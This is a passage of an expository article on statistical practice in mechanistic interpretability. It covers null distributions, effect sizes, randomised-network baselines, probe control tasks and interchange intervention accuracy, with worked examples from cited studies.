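# Effect-size thresholds and null distributions in mechanistic interpretability, and the comparison of results across studies

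## Scores, effect sizes and null distributions: the background

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers propose that some part of a trained network does a particular job, then test the proposal by experiment. The result is usually a number, such as the share of cases in which the proposal predicted the network's output, or the fraction of the network's performance that one small piece reproduces alone. For most of these measures, nobody has established which values count as large, or what value a network without the proposed structure would produce. Authors therefore mostly compare scores within one study, such as those of two methods tested on the same network and data. Readers often can't tell which of two studies found the stronger effect.

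### Networks, circuits and interventions

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which successive layers update. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe this running vector as a shared communication channel, the residual stream. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Heads and MLPs read from the stream and add their results back to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the arithmetic is

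stream after a layer = stream before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP.

At any depth, the residual stream equals the starting vectors plus everything the components have added so far. This makes it feasible to ask how much one head contributed.

Training sets the network's weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the values the network computes from those weights and a particular input. Some scores use only the weights, while others use activations and so depend on which inputs the researcher chose.

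A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections hypothesised to carry out one behaviour. The standard small example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, such as by predicting C after A B C A B. One attention head copies information about each token to the position after it. A head in a later layer, the induction head, uses that information to find the token that followed the earlier B.

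To test such a hypothesis, researchers intervene: they change an internal value and observe what happens to the output. An ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution, for example by replacing it with zero or with its average over many inputs. In activation patching, the replacement comes from a run of the same network on a different input. Either way the effect of the intervention is a subtraction,

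effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the intervention),

where M is some measure of performance, often the network's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. Suppose that preference is 3 units normally and 1 unit after the ablation of a head. The head's effect is 2 units, and nothing in the subtraction settles whether 2 units is a lot.

### Chance, size and sufficiency

Three questions about a score are easy to confuse: whether chance could have produced it, how large it is, and whether it is large enough to support the paper's claim.

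The question about chance calls for a null distribution, meaning the values that the score would take if the claimed structure were absent. The p-value is the probability, under that distribution, of a score at least as extreme as the one observed. (It is not the probability that the claim is false, though people often read it that way.) *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a recipe for networks. Take B systems that lack the structure, run the whole analysis on each, and compute

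p = (1 + number of null scores that equal or exceed the observed one) / (B + 1).

With 20 null systems the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, about 0.048. With 100 it is about 0.01.

A p-value loses its usual meaning when a researcher computes many and reports only the lowest. GPT-2 small, an older and much-studied language model, has 144 attention heads. Anyone who tests all of them at the 0.05 level should expect about seven to pass even if none is related to the behaviour. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using an analysis common at the time, they found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar test on BERT, another older language model, with entirely random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's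 internal values correlated with the sentiment of the text at p < 0.05. The paper deliberately omits the correction for multiple tests and notes that these weak correlations would probably not be significant with it.

Size needs a different kind of number. The plainest effect size is a raw difference, such as two percentage points of accuracy. To compare differences across scales, statisticians divide by a measure of spread, and two such ratios come up constantly. The standardised score is

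z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀,

where x is the observed score and μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the null distribution. Cohen's d, which takes its name from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, compares two groups of observations:

d = (m₁ − m₂) / s,

where m₁ and m₂ are the group means and s is the pooled standard deviation of the individual observations, a weighted combination of the spread within each group. Cohen also proposed which values to call small, medium and large.

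The two formulas look alike but can give very different values for the same difference. Suppose a method predicts a yes-or-no outcome with accuracy 0.52 over 10,000 independent trials, where guessing would give 0.50. Under guessing, a single trial has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the average of 10,000 trials has a standard deviation of 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005, so z = 0.02/0.005 = 4. Guessing would produce a deviation at least that large, in either direction, about six times in 100,000. The method is therefore almost certainly better than guessing, but it is nearly useless as a predictor because it gets only two more cases right in every 100. Dividing the same difference by the standard deviation of a single trial, much as Cohen's d does, gives 0.02/0.5 = 0.04.

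In this setting z equals d times the square root of the number of trials, so a researcher can raise z as far as patience and computing budget allow while the effect stays exactly as it was:

| Accuracy (guessing = 0.50) | Independent trials | z | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 100 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 0.52 | 10,000 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 0.52 | 1,000,000 | 40 | 0.04 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

In the last row, by contrast, the accuracy of 0.70 is a much bigger effect, but with only 20 trials, guessing by coin flip would score at least that high about 6% of the time.

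Trials in interpretability experiments are often not independent, because they reuse the same inputs. For example, swapping activations between every ordered pair of 100 prompts gives 9,900 trials. A formula that treats these trials as independent will usually make σ₀ too small and z too large.

z can also mislead because σ₀ depends on the null. If the null is guessing, σ₀ shrinks as trials accumulate. If the null is a collection of randomised networks, σ₀ also includes the differences between those networks, which more trials do not remove. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has an example with both nulls. It trains probes (simple models that read a property off a network's activations) to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names inside Pythia-160m, a small language model. At the input, before any layer has acted, the probe's R² (the share of variation it predicts)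 is about 0.45, which gives a z of about 100 against guessing. For the last layers, z is about 25 against a version of the network with randomised layers, although the paper describes the improvement in R² over that baseline as slight. The z is large because this modest gain was measured very precisely.

Whether a score is large enough depends on the claim, and no formula can determine it. An accuracy of 0.52 can be enough to refute the claim that a method has no information about the outcome, but it isn't enough to show that researchers have found the mechanism. Sometimes no score would be enough, because the score measures something other than what the claim is about. For example, a probe may read a concept off a network's activations with near-perfect accuracy, but this leaves open whether the network computes the concept or uses it.

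*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, a 2026 paper, asks researchers who report finding nothing to state their minimum detectable effect, the smallest real effect their study was likely to detect. At the usual settings (a two-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detection), this is roughly 2.8 standard errors. In the accuracy example, that is 0.014 above guessing with 10,000 trials and 0.14 with 100 trials, so a study with 100 trials that finds nothing has not ruled out an accuracy of 0.60. The paper's sample wording also includes a null distribution whose 95th percentile is 0.41, meaning that chance alone produces a higher score one time in twenty. A score of 0.35 is therefore within the range expected from chance, but anyone who assumed a chance level of zero would have taken it for a real finding.

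### What a score of 0.85 leaves open

To interpret a reported score of 0.85, a reader needs to know the chance level, the uncertainty and the conditions that produced the score.

An accuracy of 0.85 looks strong on a balanced yes-or-no task, where guessing gives 0.50. It looks much less strong if 80% of the right answers are "yes", because always answering "yes" scores 0.80. If the same analysis gives 0.84 on a network with random weights, training accounts for very little of the score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result from an experiment with probes for sentiment on 1,000 sentences, at every layer of the trained BERT and of 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Every trained layer beat guessing by a wide margin. The later layers showed a clear upward trend, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. In a companion test on parts of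 speech, only the middle layers stood out. For that test, the paper's explanation is that the input vectors already contain much of the information, which survives a pass through random layers. The comparison therefore changes the quantity of interest from the accuracy itself to the trained network's gain over the random one. It does not show that the trained layers lack the information.

Uncertainty can matter just as much. If a score of 0.85 comes from 17 successes in 20 independent trials, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.95. If it comes from 1,700 successes in 2,000 trials, the interval runs from 0.83 to 0.87. Papers often omit this interval. For example, they typically report a single figure for interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps of internal values after which the network's output matches that of a hypothesised algorithm. Yet researchers estimate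 this accuracy from a finite sample of swaps, often after a search with random elements.

The conditions behind a score include the dataset, the kind of ablation, the performance measure and the search settings. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a flip rate of 0.73 for circuit evidence under individually defensible changes to the analysis. Fixing the performance measure, the most influential single choice, removed only 0.14 of that. If this holds widely, readers can't even tell which circuit did better when one paper reports 0.85 and another 0.75 without giving the conditions.

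### The lack of agreed measures

Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), statisticians outside the field, write in their review *High-Dimensional Statistics* that interventions can validate a hypothesis about a circuit, but that there is no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable. Roughly, an interpretation is complete if it leaves out nothing that matters, minimal if it includes nothing that doesn't, and generalizable if it holds beyond the inputs studied. Maleki, Sen and colleagues suggest that statisticians could define a "variance explained" for circuits, analogous to R² in regression. They also warn that many current findings rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative assessment.

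Researchers in the field give a similar account. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions, and that faithful explanations are often hard to distinguish from plausible ones. They find no consensus even on which networks to use as shared test cases. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of accepted metrics for how faithful, complete or useful an interpretation is as one of the field's main challenges.

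Barez and colleagues describe more specifically how the metrics differ between methods. Researchers judge sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many rarely active features, by reconstruction error and sparsity. They judge circuits by how much behaviour the circuit recovers, and steering vectors, which are directions added to activations to shift behaviour, by how much the behaviour changes. All three can steer a model's output, but the usual scores do not allow someone choosing between them to compare them. The survey adds that many papers do not adequately compare their method with simple baselines such as random activations.

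These are reviewers' judgements, and they are not fully independent, since the statistics review cites Sharkey and colleagues on the lack of objective measures. Still, they come from different groups over more than a year, and there are concrete examples of the disagreements they describe. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two research teams that analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model, though each explanation seemed valid.

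Shared benchmarks partly solve the problem of comparing results across papers. MIB, which Barez and colleagues describe in their survey, provides standard tasks for scoring circuits and causal variables, and this fixes many of the conditions that otherwise differ between papers. Researchers can then rank the scores, but a top rank doesn't show that a score is high enough to support a claim about mechanism. Barez and colleagues also propose their own evaluation framework, but they concede that its thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and will need empirical calibration.

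## How to build a null distribution for a neural network

To build a null distribution, a researcher needs many networks, or many runs of an analysis, in which the claimed structure is absent. Neural networks suit this well because anyone who has the weights can randomise one part, leave the rest unchanged and repeat the analysis. But a structure can be absent in several senses, and a score that is unusual under one null model can be ordinary under another.

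### Six null models

| Null model | What changes | Claim it can test | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | All weights, or all except the input vectors | Training produced the score | Which layers learned the structure, and whether the network uses it |
| One re-initialised block | The weights of one layer | That layer's learned weights matter to the score | What the layer computes |
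| Random rotation | The directions of the activations at one layer | Particular neurons or directions matter | Whether the layer holds the information at all |
| Shuffled labels | The pairing of inputs with labels | The activations predict the label | Whether training had anything to do with it |
| Control task | Each word gets a random label in place of the true ones | The probe does more than memorise words | Whether the network uses the property |
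| Matched random components | Random heads or features, from the same layers, replace the chosen ones | The chosen components matter more than others like them | What they compute, and whether another set would do as well |

Comparing a trained model with the same architecture with random weights shows what training added, as in the BERT probing experiments described earlier. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) makes this comparison when measuring how well small language models predict recorded brain responses, and calls its random-weight models "a matched reference, not a permutation null". The comparison shows whether training improves the predictions beyond what the architecture, the tokenizer and the fitted readout achieve on their own. To test whether the models predict the responses at all, a researcher would shuffle the responses instead.

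Re-initialising one block (the attention heads and MLP of one layer) narrows the claim to what that layer learned. But if the researcher measures the score further on in the network, the later layers receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, so a lower score may only reflect general disruption.

A random rotation multiplies all the activations at one layer by the same random orthogonal matrix. This preserves the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, but the vectors no longer line up with particular neurons or with the weights of other components. The rotation is a suitable null for testing a claim that one neuron stands for one concept. It is useless for an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives exactly the same score as before. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) derives the exact mean and variance under random rotation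 for one weight-based score, which measures how far one attention head reads what another writes, so that score needs no sampling.

Shuffling labels is the classic permutation test. It takes little compute because the network does not have to run again. But it is easy to pass. Even a network with random weights can legitimately pass it when the words in a text are enough to predict the label.

The details of the shuffle can decide the result. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tests whether several interpretability scores predict how well 21 language models transfer between languages. One of the scores, ANC, had a correlation of 0.84 with transfer. Shuffling the transfer results freely across all 21 models gave p = 0.0001, but shuffling them only within model families gave p = 0.405. Most of the correlation therefore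 came from differences between families. Another score, ILO, passed both tests, with p = 0.014 within families. (With so few models per family the stricter test has little power, so 0.405 does not show that ANC is unrelated to transfer inside a family.)

### The Monte Carlo test

The test itself is the same for every null model:

1. Fix the score, the null model and the number of null draws, B.
2. Run the complete analysis on the real network and record its score.
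3. Make B null versions, run the complete analysis on each and record those scores too.
4. Compute p as before: (1 + null scores at least as large) / (B + 1).

If the real network has no more structure than the B null versions, its score is one more draw from the same distribution, and the probability that it is the highest of the B + 1 scores is 1/(B + 1). This is why the p-value formula adds 1 to both the numerator and the denominator.

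With B = 20, p falls below 0.05 only if the real score exceeds all 20 null scores, since a single null score at or above it raises p to 2/21, or 0.095. With B = 100, p stays below 0.05 with up to four null scores at or above the real one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the formula keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any B. Extra draws improve the test's resolution and its power to detect a real effect.

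The word "complete" in steps 2 and 3 is easy to overlook. A researcher who tried twelve layers and reported the best one has to take the best of twelve in every null version as well. If each layer of a null network independently has a 5% chance of reaching the observed score, at least one of the twelve will reach it 46% of the time. Each null version also has to repeat any tuning of settings and any search over heads or directions.

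Since p depends only on ranks, it is 1/101 whether the real score beats all 100 null scores narrowly or by a factor of ten. A paper that reports only p therefore omits the effect size. Reporting the mean and spread of the null scores requires no extra experiments and lets readers compute the gain over the null.

### Many tests at once

When a study tests every head, layer or feature, the simplest way to limit false positives is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, each head needs a p-value of at most 0.05/144, about 0.00035. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less, however the tests depend on each other. It takes a lot of computation with a Monte Carlo test, which needs at least 2,879 null draws to reach a p-value that low.

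In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) applied the correction across the attention heads of protein language models and also compared the results with a null model with randomly shuffled attention weights. In one model, the best head directed about 45% of its strong attention at pairs of amino acids in physical contact, while only 1.3% of all pairs are in contact.

Many researchers can tolerate a few false positives if they know roughly how many to expect. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

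k-th smallest p-value ≤ k × q / m,

and accepts the k smallest. Here q is the tolerated share, often 0.05. Suppose the ten smallest p-values among 144 heads are all 0.003. None passes Bonferroni. Under Benjamini–Hochberg the limit for the tenth is 10 × 0.05/144 = 0.0035, so all ten pass. The guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related. Wang used the procedure to select 1,051 of 28,512 candidate connections between the heads of GPT-2. It suits a shortlist like that, which later experiments can check. For a claim about one named head, Bonferroni is the safer choice.

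A null distribution of maxima removes the need for a separate multiple-comparisons correction. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares the mean activation of each autoencoder feature on two groups of inputs. The largest difference for any feature was 31.55. The paper then shuffles the group labels 200 times and records the largest difference each time. These maxima averaged 1.43, and none reached 31.55, so p is 1/201. One test is enough for all the features because each shuffled maximum is taken over the full set, just as the observed maximum is.

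The same paper notes that dividing each difference by the feature's standard deviation would have made the scores larger under shuffled labels than under real ones, because the divisor is mostly noise when the labels are shuffled.

### Findings on randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found correlations in a random BERT, using tests that each paired one layer with one principal component (a direction along which the activations vary strongly). A correction for multiple tests can address these correlations. A probe trained on the same random activations also reached non-trivial accuracy on unseen sentences.

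The paper's appendix covers a harder case, in which scores are far above guessing but not above those of randomised networks. Correcting for multiple tests does not help, because the random activations do carry the information. In the test with place names, the researchers randomised the transformer blocks of Pythia-160m 100 times but kept its trained input vectors. The probe's R² was about 0.45 at the input and still about 0.38 after all the random blocks. Compared with guessing, a last-layer R² of 0.38 would look like a strong result, even though none of the transformer blocks had learned anything.

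Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made the same comparison for sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each in five versions:

- the normal trained model;
- a model with new random weights, drawn so that each weight matrix kept its original mean and variance;
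- the same, but with the trained input and output embeddings left in place;
- the model as it was before training began;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's input vector, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

To score a feature, one language model writes an explanation of when the feature is active. A language model then uses the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in new examples activate the feature. The score is the AUROC, the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features per autoencoder. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained network and the random-weight networks overlapped at every layer they tested, while scores for the version with noise inputs stayed near 0.5. Measures of how well the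 autoencoder reconstructs the activations followed a broadly similar pattern.

The explanations describe real regularities in when features are active, since their scores are well above those for the noise version. But the random-weight versions score about as well, so those regularities need not come from anything the network learned.

An autoencoder may find features in a random network because the network's inputs are already sparse. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few feature directions out of many, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is still a sum of a few directions, with the same coefficients z. An autoencoder can recover those features even though the network is untrained. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random layers preserve this sparsity and may even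 increase it, but they did not determine which effect explains the results in transformers.

The finding has limits. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had found that the explanation score separated trained from random networks well. Heap and colleagues also found a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. This spread grew in later layers of the trained network, whereas features of the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few. They explicitly do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained networks, only that average scores miss the difference.

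A null built from random weights depends on how the weights are randomized. The versions that kept the scale of the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained original did. Some scores also have no usable value on a random network. For example, one common autoencoder score is the share of the model's predictive performance that remains when reconstructions replace the activations, but a random network predicts text too badly for that share to be meaningful.

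Researchers have reported similar artefacts for other methods, including high interchange intervention accuracy in networks with random weights. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls ruling out such artefacts a low bar. Two incompatible explanations of the same network can both score better on it than on any of its random copies.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe is itself a trained model, so its accuracy may partly reflect what the probe learned by heart. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an older language model. For the control task they gave every distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and kept that tag for all the word's occurrences. Nothing about grammar helps with this task, so a probe has to recognise each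 word and memorise its tag. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Although the two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, the neural probe could have reached its score largely by memorising words. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, one probe did better on the random control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%).

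Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that words are easier to identify from it.

Other researchers objected to the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but argues that control tasks are too unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model just memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on the control task comes from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's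 other tests suggested the opposite. If the probed network's representations help with the random task, control accuracy doesn't cleanly measure what the probe can memorise.

Researchers still use the idea despite these objections, and now adapt the control to the shortcut they are concerned about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes' AUROC was on average 0.284 higher with real labels than with shuffled ones in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 higher in Qwen 2.5 7B, and all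 50 probes showed a gain. Position therefore can't fully explain the probes' performance.

### Matched random components

To test whether a set of attention heads carries out a task, researchers usually remove those heads and measure how much performance falls. Removing any heads may lower performance, so they also need to remove random heads for comparison. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) uses a matched control that removes the same number of random heads from each of the same layers, excluding the chosen heads.

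Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, used two such controls. They grouped features of the language model Gemma-2-2B by concept and tried to change its answers, for example from one state capital to another, by suppressing some features and amplifying others. This succeeded for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of places with their labelled groups, and for 0.7% with the same number of random features in each layer. The random control is somewhat weak, since most random features may have hardly any effect on the answer. The second control therefore used the features with the most influence on the output, up to the same total influence as the labelled groups, and succeeded for 4.2%.

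A random control is a single draw from a distribution, and the distribution can be wide. Xu originally reported one random draw per condition, then repeated one of the controls with eight new seeds on three models. The score is the model's accuracy at continuing repeated sequences:

| Model | Accuracy with all heads | With the original random heads removed | Range over eight new draws |
|---|---|---|---|
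| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 3.85–15.60% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 0.65–28.30% |

The eight new draws for Pythia 1B averaged 8%, whereas the original draw alone would suggest that removing random heads makes the model nine times as accurate. Xu could not find a consistent mechanism behind that extreme value. Xu recommends at least five seeds when the control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one seed adequate when the effect is small. The OLMoE results are a reason to use more than one seed even then, because a single draw doesn't show how wide the distribution is. The original OLMoE draw looked unremarkable, but another gave 15.60%.

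The effect of deleting random dimensions also varies between models. Wang measured induction gain, which is how much better a model predicts a block of random tokens the second time it appears, and then deleted two dimensions from the residual stream. In six models, deleting two random dimensions removed 3.0% of the gain or less (the median of five draws), while deleting the two that Wang's method selected removed 82–96%. In a seventh model, GPT-Neo-125M, deleting two random dimensions removed 60–98%, and Wang left that model out of the comparison. A fixed rule such as "removing 80% of the ability shows that a subspace is critical" could therefore label random dimensions in GPT-Neo as critical, and a control borrowed from another model would not reveal the error.

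In a separate experiment, Wang switched off a group of 30 heads in GPT-2 small. This removed 94.7% of the induction gain, against a median of 1.9% for five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the original group. The difference is large, but five random draws cannot give a Monte Carlo p-value below 1/6. A p-value of 0.05 or lower requires at least 19 draws.

### What a study could have detected

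A random control may show no significant effect because the study has low statistical power, meaning a low probability of detecting an effect of a given size. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (Basavaraj and Kumar, November 2026), a paper on a proposed change to attention, reports its smallest detectable effects.

In each attention head, every token has a value vector, the information the head would copy from that token. The head's output at a token often points partly along that token's own value vector. Some designers treat this part of the output as redundant and remove it. Basavaraj and Kumar first checked the alignment against a null by comparing each output with the value vector of a randomly chosen earlier token in the same text. In Pythia-6.9B, the average cosine (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.340 with the token's own vector and 0.198 with an earlier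 token's, so the null accounts for 58% of the alignment. Across nine models, this share ranged from 48% to 63%.

This null also depends on the length of the text. In GPT-2, the share of the alignment left after subtracting the null rose from 0.235 with 64 tokens to 0.412 with 1,024. The raw alignment hardly changed, so nearly all of the increase came from the null. Two studies could report quite different effects for the same network just because one used longer texts.

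Next they trained three versions of a small model with 50.9 million parameters: one unchanged, one with removal along the token's own value vector, and one with removal along a fixed random direction. In both altered versions the model learned how much to remove. They trained each version with the same eight seeds, and runs with the same seed shared their starting weights and training data order. This pairing cancels much of the variation between seeds. They measured the loss, which is prediction error in nats, where lower is better.

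| Comparison | Difference in loss (nats) | p | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-value removal against unchanged | −0.0029 | 0.0023 | 0.00182 |
| Random direction against unchanged | +0.0011 | 0.197 | 0.00215 |
| Own-value removal against random direction | −0.0040 | 0.0018 | not given |

They computed the smallest detectable effect at the usual settings as 2.9 × σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences and n is the number of pairs. The multiplier is slightly too low for eight pairs, because a t-test with so few pairs needs an effect of roughly 3.3 standard errors. This puts the detection limits nearer 0.0021 and 0.0024. Halving them would require about four times as many seeds.

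The random direction's effect of 0.0011 is below either limit, so the experiment cannot show that random removal is harmless. But the 95% interval for that effect runs from −0.0003 to +0.0024, which excludes an improvement as large as the 0.0029 from own-value removal. This interval is more useful than the p-value of 0.197 for supporting the claim that the direction matters. The direct comparison in the last row is better still, because a significant result beside a non-significant one does not establish that the two differ. The control still has one weakness, because it used the same random direction for every token, whereas the value vector changes from token to token. The benefit of own-value removal might therefore come from varying the direction by token.

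Measurement noise also limits power. Basavaraj and Kumar also removed the own-value part from one head at a time in already trained models, measured the effect on two separate halves of the texts, and correlated the halves across heads. The correlation was 0.80 in GPT-2 but only 0.42 in Pythia-160M. With measurements as noisy as those in Pythia-160M, even a perfect underlying relation between the effect and the alignment would produce a correlation of only about 0.65 on half the data. A weak correlation in that model is therefore poor evidence that the two are unrelated.

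## Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how well a proposed algorithm predicts a network's output after a researcher has changed some of the network's internal values. It comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a complicated system. The researcher specifies an algorithm with named intermediate variables and an alignment map, which matches each variable to part of the network's activations. If the network runs the algorithm, replacing a variable's value in the algorithm and the matching activations in the network should produce the same output.

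### One swap, and all 32

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define the score through interchange interventions, or swaps. Each swap uses two inputs, a source and a base:

1. Run the network on the source input and record the activations that stand for the chosen variable.
2. Run the network on the base input, but overwrite those activations with the recorded ones.
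3. Run the algorithm on the base input, with the variable set to the value it has for the source input.
4. Count a success if the network and the algorithm give the same output.

IIA = successful swaps / all swaps.

The definition covers every ordered pair of inputs. Most tasks have far too many pairs to test them all, so researchers usually estimate IIA from a random sample.

The paper's worked example is a tiny network that computes "p and q", with true coded as 1 and false as 0. It has two internal values, h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q and h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q, and it outputs True when h₁ + h₂ − 1 is above zero.

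| Input (p, q) | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |
| True, False | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| False, True | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| False, False | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |

The network is right on all four inputs. The proposed algorithm stores p in variable V₁ and q in variable V₂, then combines them. In the network, h₁ stands for V₁ and h₂ for V₂. We swap V₁, using (True, False) as the source and (False, True) as the base. The algorithm takes p = True from the source and q = True from the base, so it answers True. The network takes h₁ = 0.45 from the source and h₂ = 0.50 from the base. The sum comes to −0.05, so the network answers False and the swap fails.

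Four inputs give 16 ordered pairs, and with two variables there are 32 swaps. Six of them fail, so IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The algorithm's answer is False in 24 of the 32 swaps, so a network that always answered False would score 75%. All six failures are among the eight swaps where the answer should be True, and the other two of those eight swap (True, True) into itself, which changes nothing. Without the eight swaps of an input into itself, the network gets 18 of 24 right, the same as if it always answered False.

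The score is also sensitive to small changes in the network. In four of the six failures, the sum is exactly zero, which is on the boundary. Changing the −1 to −0.99 would turn those four into successes and raise IIA to 93.75% without changing the network's answers on the four ordinary inputs. Geiger and colleagues use the example to introduce a training method that rewards successful swaps, and a single training step brings this network to 100%.

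### Learning the alignment map

In the example, each variable has its own neuron, but real networks often spread a variable over many neurons, and each neuron may contribute to several variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the alignment map by gradient descent.

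DAS rotates a layer's activations by multiplying them by an orthogonal matrix. It then replaces a chosen number of the rotated coordinates with those from the source run, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts only the matrix, not the network or the algorithm, so that the network's output after a swap matches the algorithm's.

A second "p and q" network in the paper shows why rotation helps. Its weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so the internal values h₁ and h₂ each mix p and q. The network outputs True when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. With (True, True) as the source and (False, True) as the base, swapping h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network wrongly outputs False. Rotating the internal values by −20 degrees makes the first coordinate p and the second q, so swapping the first coordinate gives the right answer.

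The main experiment used a small network that receives four objects and decides whether the first two are equal to each other exactly when the last two are. Geiger and colleagues tested three algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly. One computes both equalities before combining them, one computes only the left equality as a separate step, and one merely stores the first object. The results for the first layer, which has 16 neurons in this version, were:

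| Algorithm | 1 dimension swapped | 2 dimensions | 8 dimensions | Search over groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Left equality | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| First object | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The score of 1.00 is convincing mainly because the same method, with the same number of dimensions, gave 0.52 for the algorithm that stores the first object. But both scores are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to train the map.

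The same paper's second experiment suggests that a variable can have a perfect IIA even if the network does not store it separately. In a BERT model that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found an IIA of 1.00 for a variable recording whether one word entails another ("dog" entails "mammal"). A further search split that representation into two parts, each storing the identity of one word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The network had apparently stored the identities of the two words, and the entailment variable only described the pair.

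Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which performed at chance on the equality task. IIA stayed near 0.50 in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because a larger layer gives DAS more random structure to search.

### Choices that move the score

The chance level depends on the number of possible outputs and how often each occurs. With two equally common answers it is 0.50, and with ten it is 0.10. A useful second null is a network on which the swap has no effect. This network succeeds whenever the algorithm's answer is the same before and after the swap, which in the "p and q" example is again 75% of the time. Researchers can bring this rate to 50% by sampling pairs so that half of the swaps should change the answer.

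How researchers sample the swaps can matter even more. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) treats IIA as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions, and shows the effect of changing that distribution. Asiaee builds reduced versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, each with 256 of the 512 units in one layer, and compares each one with the original under matching swaps. In these swaps, each of the 256 units takes its value from the source image with probability p.

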